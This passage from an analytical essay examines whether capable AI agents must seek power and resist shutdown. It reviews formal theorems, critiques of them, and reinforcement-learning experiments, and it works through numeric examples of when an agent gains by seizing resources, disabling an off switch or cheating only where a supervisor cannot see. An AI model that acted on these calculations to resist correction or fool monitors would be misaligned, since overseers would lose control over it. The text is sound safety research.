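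The argument depends mostly on the agent being indifferent to a region, but an agent that does care about a region may be no better for the people who live there. In the Bit Universe, such an agent turns nearly all of the region's bits into 1s or burns them, regardless of what the inhabitants want. This part of the example shows less than it seems to, because the agent's scoring can't express a preference for leaving things as they are. An agent that scored each bit in h by whether it stayed unchanged would leave the region alone if it gave those bits enough weight. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the agents people build would have such a preference.

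The other main premise is that an agent can acquire resources without using up many of its own. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can take Earth's energy as well as the greater supply elsewhere, so it would have reason to leave Earth's resources only if they were worth less than what it used up to get them. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds an average of about 10⁸ joules in living matter.

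This is a good answer to Tipler if the agent's goal is open-ended. The figures also suggest that an agent that planned to stay would have more reason to cover the land with solar panels than to burn the forests, because burning all the living matter on a square metre of land would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Covering the land would be about as bad for the people living there. But the figures describe only what an agent could gain, and how much it could lose depends on what its opponents could do, which the paper doesn't estimate.

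### What acquisition costs

The second paperclip machine required nothing beyond the ten steps it took to build. Suppose it also needs maintenance that reduces output by 0.3 of a paperclip per step. Building it then increases the total only if more than 24 steps remain, and over 40 steps the yield is 51 paperclips, compared with 60 without maintenance.

An agent can benefit from giving up a resource it already has if that resource requires upkeep. Bostrom's example is intelligence in the sea squirt. The larva swims about looking for a rock, and once it has attached itself to one, it digests part of its own brain.

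Timing can count for or against acquiring resources. A machine with fifteen steps left would gain too little from spending ten of them on building. But Omohundro argues that an agent should acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them. An agent can also postpone the need for more resources by using what it has more efficiently. If the paperclip machine spent four steps making itself 50 per cent faster, it would make 54 paperclips in 40 steps without a second machine.

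Resources often belong to somebody else. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways an agent would be motivated to get them. These all count as resource acquisition, but their consequences are very different. Thorstad's hope to be paid every month is also a desire for resources, and it threatens nobody.

Suppose a neighbour owns a second paperclip machine. Our machine can hire it for 0.4 of a paperclip per step, or spend two steps trying to seize it. If the seizure fails, people switch our machine off for good. Let p be the probability that the seizure succeeds.

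| Method | Expected paperclips in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Work alone | 40 |
| Build a second machine, with upkeep | 51 |
| Build a second machine, without upkeep | 60 |
| Hire the neighbour's machine | 40 × 1.6 = 64 |
| Seize the neighbour's machine | 76p |

Seizure beats hiring only if p is greater than 64/76, or about 84 per cent. If our machine wanted only fifteen paperclips, it would have no reason to risk a seizure, because it could reach its goal without one.

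Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on this kind of comparison. If C is the value of cooperating, S the value of successful aggression and F the value of failed aggression, and S is greater than F, an agent does better to attack when

p > (C − F)/(S − F).

People can change each term. If a failed seizure only wasted two steps, F would be 38 instead of 0 and the threshold would fall to about 68 per cent, so the threat of shutdown keeps the threshold higher. If the neighbour lowered the rent to 0.2, C would be 72 and the threshold would rise to about 95 per cent. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and credibly committing to make cooperation nearly as good for those systems as successful aggression.

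### Would a powerful agent prefer to trade?

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives some reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both sides get what they want for half the energy it would take to make it themselves. But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spent on one, so it would gain far more by taking the person's energy than by trading, unless it expected to lose by trying or had a goal that ruled out taking it.

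The stronger party's gain from trade can also be small. In an example from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, two countries make hotdogs and buns. Trade reduces the labour needed in the less productive country from 50 hours to 45, but in the more productive one only from 26 to 25. An extra hour of negotiation and transport would cancel the more productive country's gain.

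AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* makes the best case on the other side. Trade can create new value as well as exchange existing goods, which the stronger party could take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us if we could bargain with them, and we can't get that service by seizing what they own. The argument applies to skilled work that a person does better willingly than under threat, and it weakens as the agent becomes able to do the work easily itself.

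Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion from their model. Agents trade and cooperate as long as this brings in more than force would, and we can reasonably expect that only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent that is growing more powerful could therefore keep an agreement for years and then break it with no change in its goals. At a rent of 0.4, our machine hires when a seizure has an 80 per cent chance of success and seizes when the chance is 90 per cent.

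People who foresee such a change have a reason to act first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that cooperation with an AI can be stable only if the AI expects a takeover attempt to leave it worse off. Otherwise, a rational policymaker would try to shut it down beforehand.

That condition can hold even when the AI is certain to win, because winning still takes time. If our machine were certain to win, it would gain 76 paperclips from a seizure. The neighbour could make hiring at least as good as seizure by charging a rent of 0.1 paperclips per step or less, but would then earn at most 4 paperclips in 40 steps.

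## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Other theorems rest on an argument similar to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, but about options instead of resources. An agent can achieve most goals more easily from a position that leaves more options open, and being switched off leaves almost none. The theorems prove results about how many of an agent's possible goals would favour staying on. They don't prove that capable agents must resist shutdown, which would settle much of the question about inevitability.

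### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the world as a set of states, like the squares on a board, with actions that take the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects for each step it spends there. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

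They define the power of a state as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. To calculate it, one draws a reward function at random, works out the most reward an agent could collect from that state onwards, and averages the result over all the possible draws. With discount factor γ,

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward of the present state).

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

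Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays off and collects the same reward at every step, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to either of two places and stay there gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three places to choose from, its power is 3/4.

### Counting the permutations

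We can't tell what agents will do from higher average value alone, so Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in corner A or corner B. It cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards to assign to the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0.

| Off | Corner A | Corner B | Best choice |
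|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room |

The room is a better option than being off in four of the six permutations. If the room had a third corner and the fourth reward were 2, it would be the better option in 18 of the 24 permutations. With n corners and no tied rewards, it is the better option in n/(n + 1) of the permutations.

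The proof pairs each permutation in which being off is best with the one produced by swapping the rewards of Off and corner A. In the second permutation, corner A is best, so the agent enters the room. Permutations that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour the room. The same reasoning proves the general theorem, which applies whenever the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. "Most" then means that at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

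This holds for any starting reward function, however strange, which is a strength. But the tendency has exceptions, because two of the six reward functions in the table make shutdown the best choice for an agent that plans perfectly and cares about the distant future as much as the present. The inevitability claim is therefore false within the model.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem can't show that having a body produces a drive to survive, because none of its premises involves a body. The states could be squares in a video game or positions in a digital process, and damage to hardware matters only if it leads to a state with fewer options.

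It does assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which takes into account every consequence of every action, including those of someone pressing the off switch. This assumption already includes several premises of the coffee argument, such as that the agent has a self-model and chooses by consequences. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that optimality is demanding. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore also define a version of power that counts only the policies an agent can find. By this measure, using the same random rewards as before, an agent that knows how to reach three of five possible end states has a power of 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

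The discount factor matters when the options lie further away. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a passage before it reaches a corner, while it can switch off immediately. Call the four rewards s for being off, p for the passage, and a and b for the corners. The agent does better to enter the passage when

(1 − γ)p + γ × max(a, b) > s.

With rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0, the 24 permutations divide as follows:

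| Discount factor | Favour being off | Favour the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 16 |

At γ = 0.5, most permutations favour shutdown. This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, whose result for all discount factors requires the larger set of futures to contain a full copy of the smaller one. Here it doesn't, because the agent can stay off but can't stay in the passage. Their more widely applicable result about shutdown concerns the limiting case γ = 1, in which only the long-run average reward counts. So in this example, a long horizon does make shutdown a bad choice in more permutations. Eight permutations would still favour shutdown even if the agent were more far-sighted, because in those being off earns more than either corner.

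The model also treats being off as a single state whose reward the agent keeps collecting, whereas death in AIXI always counts as 0. Optimal actions often lead to more power, but not always. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the more powerful position is a detour for most reward functions. They state that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

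### Power on a grid

The same definition shows how a planning horizon changes which positions are powerful. Compare a spot next to two end states with one that is a step further from nine. The first has a power of 2/3 whatever the discount factor. The second has a power of

0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ,

which is 0.54 when γ = 0.1 and about 0.90 when γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent has more power beside the small cluster, and a far-sighted one has more on the way to the large one.

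In a series of studies from 2022, Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, extended this measure to small grid worlds with more than one agent, with help from Simon Suo. Even when the agents' final goals were unrelated, they tended on average to compete over instrumental states, since a position that was good for one was often bad for the other. Harris then added a simple physical interaction by forbidding the agents to occupy the same square, and reported a stronger effect.

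That rule is the closest this work comes to giving an agent a body, but it covers only taking up space, not needing maintenance. The overall results show how agents with randomly drawn goals value positions on small grids. Harris describes them as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. They help find where conflicts arise, but they provide little evidence about the goals that training produces.

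### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents choose optimally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing an adjustable setting, such as its reward function, can redirect its choice. If every setting that leads to one outcome has n distinct counterparts that lead elsewhere, at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere.

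Their example is Pac-Man, who can move left and be killed by a ghost, or move right and reach a cherry or an apple. They compare several ways of choosing:

- A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and avoids the ghost in four permutations out of six.
- A random chooser gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, so it survives two times in three whatever its setting.
- A chooser with a dial numbered 1 to 6 picks the ghost only at 1, and survives at the other five settings.
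- A "stubborn" chooser always picks the ghost. It isn't retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem no longer requires a clever agent, or even one with goals. But this generality weakens the word "tend". Knowing that five of a dial's six settings are safe tells us little about a Pac-Man whose owner always turns it to 1. Turner and Tadepalli reply, in effect, that useful AI systems will need to be retargetable so that people can direct them to many tasks, and they speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. That seems right, but it describes what a training method could produce, whereas developers choose settings for a reason. In the earlier paper with Smith, they also concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to avoid ones that reward seeking power.

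Turner had further doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, presents the later theory as carrying the results over from optimal policies to learned, real-world ones. But in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, from the same year, Turner argued that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a network that is best understood as optimising its reward. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli write that reward changes the network during training, and so affects how it generalises, but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. If so, the number of reward functions that would favour survival isn't a direct measure of how many trained agents would seek it. As Clark puts it, the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, "not facts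 about any fixed agent".

### Agents shaped by training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that an agent may learn a goal that differs from its training reward, and consider all the goals for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent in training for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

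Now place a trained agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has put no constraint on the rewards of states it never visited, so any permutation of those rewards still fits the training. The argument then has three steps:

1. The agent collects the reward of the shutdown state only once, but can collect that of a recurrent state, meaning one it can keep returning to, many times.
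2. If shutdown is optimal, it must therefore have a higher reward than any recurrent state the agent can visit often enough.
3. Swapping those two rewards makes carrying on better than shutting down, and the new reward function fits the training equally well.

"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If the agent can reach a state on its third step and stay there, the number is

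γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ),

which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62. For a state that it can reach only on its tenth step, the threshold is about 0.82. Suppose these are the only two recurrent states. With γ = 0.7, only the nearer one counts, and the theorem guarantees that at least half of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With γ = 0.9, both count and the guarantee rises to two-thirds. This is the clearest formal link between a long horizon and shutdown resistance, and it is still a link to a larger share of goals.

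Krakovna and Kramar list what they had to assume:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Systems whose behaviour no single goal explains |
| Training selects at random among the goals that fit | Any pull towards simpler or more familiar goals |
| There are finitely many states and actions | Continuous or unbounded worlds |
| No reward is negative | Agents that would rather stop |
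| The discount factor is high | Short-sighted agents |
| The agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training | Most new situations that resemble old ones |

The swap can fail without the assumption about negative rewards. If shutdown gives a reward of −5 once and staying on gives −1 at each of a hundred steps, swapping the two numbers makes staying on even worse. Under the last assumption, the theorem would not apply to an agent whose developer included shutdown in its training, because the reward of the shutdown state would no longer be free to vary.

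Thorstad mainly criticizes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that goals are selected at random. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even though the situation is new. Under the assumption, however, nothing learned about garden snakes makes stealing the albino one less likely. Thorstad argues that capable models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

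This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. CoinRun shows that agents can apply the wrong lesson to new cases, but even there the agent went somewhere training had made attractive, not to a random place. The theorem does establish that good behaviour in training isn't enough to rule out shutdown resistance elsewhere. How likely resistance is depends on which goals training favours among those that fit the good behaviour. Counting arguments about trained networks raise the same issue.

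### Do permuted goals tell us about an actual agent?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad makes a similar objection to the original theorem. An agent that values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Many permutations of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has, so the permutations matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

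Thorstad compares a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Suppose the person could also blackmail her, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500. The four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. This doesn't mean the person has only a one-in-four chance of helping, because upbringing and experience don't produce values at random.

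A defender can reply that we know far less about what training puts into an AI system than about what an ordinary upbringing puts into a person. Turner and colleagues say their result shows what to expect in the absence of prior information. Their result is a reasonable warning against assuming that an arbitrary reward function is safe, but it should therefore carry less weight as we learn more about a particular system.

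The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. In the two-corner example, suppose the agent can choose which of three farewell messages its screen shows after it shuts down. If each message counts as a separate state, there are five end states and 120 permutations, 72 of which favour shutdown.

Thorstad's version of this is Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything available in the other rooms, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One response is to accept this, in which case designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. The other is that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states no longer predicts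 what the agent will do, and it's unclear why it should predict the agent's behaviour when one of the options is shutdown, which is a single state.

The second response is better, but it requires us to know which differences an agent is likely to care about before counting its options can predict anything. The modelling choice already appears in technical research, since *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't escape.

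### Biases without guarantees

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what to expect from a perfectly rational agent if we know nothing about its desires. Gallow assigns a random value to each possible course of events, independently of the others and with none favoured in advance. Because the agent can care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself, it could just as well dislike tampering with a switch as like it.

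In a one-off decision, the random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts. So if "accept shutdown" and "disable the switch" are the only options and no further choices follow, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance, because it beats each rival half the time and beating one makes it more likely to beat the other. With four options, the minimum is 12.5 per cent.

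Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. The first bias arises because a sure outcome may be extremely good or extremely bad, while a coin toss between two outcomes averages their values and so is usually less extreme. The sure outcome is therefore more often the best option available, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being the best option are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This first bias need not favour survival, since the future may be less predictable if a novel and disruptive agent survives.

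The bias towards later choices is larger, and it is consistent with Turner and colleagues' results. Suppose an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose one of four later prizes. If all five values are independent draws from the same distribution, today's prize has a one in five chance of being the best, so the agent waits with 80 per cent probability.

Having more choices doesn't always improve an agent's chance of survival, though. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. With three rounds, it can plan to stop before the first, second or third round, or to play them all. Three of these four plans begin with pulling the trigger, and an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer one of them than to take the safe option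 at the start.

The example assumes that an agent is as likely to find death attractive as any other outcome. That is an odd description of a useful AI system, but it follows from knowing nothing about the agent's desires. Anyone who objects that real systems will have projects to finish is adding information about their goals, which Gallow thinks a forecast needs.

### Ranking positions without knowing the goal

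Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea by asking when one position gives an agent more power than another, regardless of the agent's goals. A position is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent could bring about from there. Tarsney defines four rankings of positions and proves what each implies for an expected-utility maximiser with random goals.

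| Position A outranks position B if | The agent's choice between them |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | A is more likely |
| A also allows a small change in any direction from every lottery in B | A has probability 1 |
| The first condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | A is at least as likely |
| The second condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | A is more likely |

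Suppose B offers a fixed 40 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of each of two others, while A offers the same chances but lets the agent move up to 10 percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 from B. It can get 0.65 from A by moving 10 points from the worst outcome to the best. Any agent that prefers one of the outcomes to another can improve its expected value in this way, so it chooses A.

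The two rankings without relabelling avoid the Dreamland problem, because a large collection of sheep-counting states doesn't include the outcomes available outside it. They also provide the best formal argument that agents have reason to survive, since an agent that can sit idle doesn't lose access to any lottery by staying on. Tarsney shows that such an agent may accept some sacrifice or risk to survive, though how much depends on its goals.

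Even probability 1 doesn't make choosing A inevitable in practice. The result applies when A has no extra drawbacks, and Tarsney expects that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy the two rankings without relabelling, because nearly every action closes off something. Disabling a switch, for example, takes effort and defies whoever wanted to press it. Tarsney also accepts that no such choice would be certain if agents could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power.

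It is also impossible to extend the rankings to every pair of positions. Tarsney's proof uses two positions. For example, with four possible outcomes, the first position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
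|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid disaster, while a demanding one wants the power to get its favourite outcome. We can't say which position a random agent will tend to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

An agent can also have power in this sense without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that any member could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each member has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it.

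An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, so we don't need to know which kind of power it prefers. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and it can try for absolute power, succeeding with probability p and getting its worst outcome if it fails. It should try if p is greater than the value of its best alternative. If that value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across agents, 99 per cent of them will try when p = 0.99, but only 10 per cent when p = 0.1.

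Some agents would still refuse at 0.99 because they are already almost perfectly satisfied, and others would refuse at any odds if they objected to the attempt itself. But someone who expects a single AI system to be able to overpower everyone else has reason to worry without knowing much about its goals. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the theorems about what an AI system would do in a world where many powerful parties can check one another.

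## How far do architecture and training decide which drives appear?

The power-seeking theorems don't specify which goals an agent has or how it chooses between plans, and both depend on how people build and train it. The contingency thesis is the view that an agent's drives come from its architecture and training, and that intelligence, a body or a long horizon is not enough on its own to produce them. This contradicts the inevitability claim but not the claim that most agents will have the drives, because a drive can depend on training and still appear after nearly every kind of training in use.

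### Intelligence and ambition

The simplest version of the thesis is that an intelligent agent need not want to be in charge. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as the counterexample. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others meddle with their goals. So the example suggests that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate, but it leaves open whether intelligence brings a drive to survive or protect one's goals.

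The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that we associate intelligence with a survival instinct because evolution gave animals both, and that engineers can build intelligence without the instinct. Russell replied in an online exchange with a small decision problem. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so the optimal policy is to press it however unlikely a shutdown is. LeCun answered that a competent designer would put safeguards into the objective.

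Russell's example refutes the claim that self-preservation must be either programmed or evolved. But Russell chose the reward and the button, and assumed an optimal policy. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout (Alex Turner) often sides with Russell but complains that nobody in the exchange identified the right question. He says they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective.

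The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the convergence argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. A person you ask for coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. This shows that intelligence is compatible with restraint. But people have many other goals, and neighbours who would object, so their restraint is weak evidence about a machine that lacks both.

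### Goals with limits

Boudry's own version concerns the kind of goal engineers give a machine. A chess engine's goal covers one game or even one move, and no engine resists a reboot, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. For more capable systems, Boudry suggests adding a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown in any way.

Whether such a clause works depends on who notices the resistance. With γ = 0.9, the agent that earns 1 per step while running has a future worth 9, and being off is worth 0. If a monitor catches 95 per cent of attempts to resist and the clause then reduces the agent's future reward to 0, resisting is still worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, which is more than being off. A penalty of 0.5 for each detected attempt would deter this agent. With γ = 0.999, the future is worth 999 and the penalty would have to exceed 52. The monitor would matter much less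 if the agent objected to resisting whether or not anyone was watching, but writing the clause into the reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that architecture can make an agent safer. A language agent stores its goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to reason about them. Its user can write "book a table for Friday, and stop if I tell you to", and the model can interpret this with a good deal of common sense. Nobody has to translate the request into a reward function, and the instruction itself includes the limit on the goal.

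Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even AI systems with alien motivations can follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers can aim for reliable obedience in dangerous situations without first giving a machine human values. But a language agent is only as obedient as its underlying model, whose dispositions come from training.

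### Two learners at a warehouse door

The cleanest evidence for the contingency thesis comes from much simpler systems. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, compare two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each keeps a table of estimates of how much discounted reward will follow from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards a target:

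new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × target,

where α is the learning rate. The algorithms differ only in the target:

- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the **best** next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action the agent **actually takes**

Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the robot's owner shuts it down and carries it inside. In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6 and ends the task. Going outside earns 0 at first, and carrying a box then earns 1. In the rain, the owner overrides the robot and makes it stop, which earns 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and suppose both learners start with the correct value for an uninterrupted trip, 0.9.

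After one rainy trip, the estimates for going outside are:

- Q-learning: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9
- Sarsa: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45

The Q-learner's estimate hasn't changed, because carrying a box was still the best action available outside, even though the owner prevented it. The Sarsa learner now values going outside less than sorting. Since it rains half the time, its estimate will also average 0.45 in the long run.

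Now add a lever by the door that disables the owner's override, at a cost of 0.1.

| Option | Value to the Q-learner | Value to the Sarsa learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go out with the override working | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Disable the override, then go out | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the Sarsa learner pulls the lever to resist interruption. The two learners have the same body, task, discount factor and weather, so none of these can explain the difference. The Q-learner forecasts less accurately, expecting 0.9 from a trip that brings 0.45 on average, and this error is why it is safe here.

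Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it if, when someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. They attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose reward. As an explicit counterexample, they prove that even an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable world can be safely interruptible, at least on average over time. They don't use AIXI for this proof, because AIXI explores too little.

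The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions can become almost certain over time but can't be certain from the start, because the agent would never learn what happens without them. They are also temporary, whereas a permanent shutdown leaves the agent nothing to learn from. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents learning side by side.

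### Off switches and whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues put similar learners into small grid worlds. Sarsa took account of interference with its actions, while Q-learning ignored it. Leike and colleagues suspected the difference arose because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows.

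Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong. They study worlds in which the action that takes place may differ from the one the agent chose, because of a supervisor, a worn motor or damage the agent has done to itself. Sarsa can be adapted to such worlds in two ways. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action that took place, and "virtual" Sarsa learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Both are on-policy, yet virtual Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning. The behavior depends on the objective that the algorithm satisfies in the long run.

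They tested these three algorithms and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies at random and keeps those that earn more reward. In one grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward if drunk but makes many later moves random, so the agent struggles to reach its goal.

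In the third test, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. Honest work earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation and ends the run with a reward of −3 if it would cheat there.

| Learner | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under the supervisor | Reward there |
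|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Picks the real task, gets caught cheating | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Picks the real task, gets caught cheating | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulation and cheats there | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves in the simulation, cheats in reality | 3 |

In the third test, each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy scored highest, with a policy that looks honest whenever the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

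The whisky column matters for claims about bodies because the learners that leave their off switch alone also fail to protect themselves from damage. Both behaviours come from ignoring anything that alters their actions. A designer can sometimes get one behaviour without the other by treating drunkenness as part of the world and the off switch as interference. So whether an agent tends to protect itself can depend on how the designer records its actions.

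These experiments used very small environments and agents that store what they learn in lookup tables, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language models. Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions according to the reward that actually followed. That is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top, although Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The experiments refute the claim that the same task and horizon must produce the same drive, but they aren't evidence that developers will get harmless blindness by default.

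### What a network learns from reward

Langlois and Everitt cite Omohundro as an example of assuming that reinforcement learning always leads to behaviour that maximises reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the related assumption that the trained network will want reward. In a common form of training, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever the network just did, rather than serving as a goal the way winning does for a chess player.

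Suppose an office robot is equally likely to tidy a desk or wander off. It tidies the desk and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, a basic policy-gradient update raises the probability of tidying from 0.50 to 0.73. If the reward had been 0, the probability would have stayed at 0.50. A device in a locked cupboard would give the robot a reward of 100, but the robot has never opened the cupboard, so the device has not affected its network. After a thousand updates like this, the robot reliably tidies desks. It may want tidy desks or approval, or it may have no goal that we would recognise, and the training procedure does not require it to represent reward at all.

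So an agent's rewards do not fully determine its drives. An agent may never acquire the goal of staying on, even if its reward grows with every step it stays on, or it may acquire that goal without being rewarded for it, if staying on regularly accompanied what its designers did reward. The same uncertainty applies to Boudry's clause, since training on it might produce an agent that dislikes resisting shutdown or one that dislikes getting caught.

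Turner's argument doesn't rule out a network coming to want reward. A capable model that understands its own training could work out what the rewards are for and aim at them, and training would then reinforce that aim. Whether a given model would do this is an empirical question.

### Counting the goals that fit

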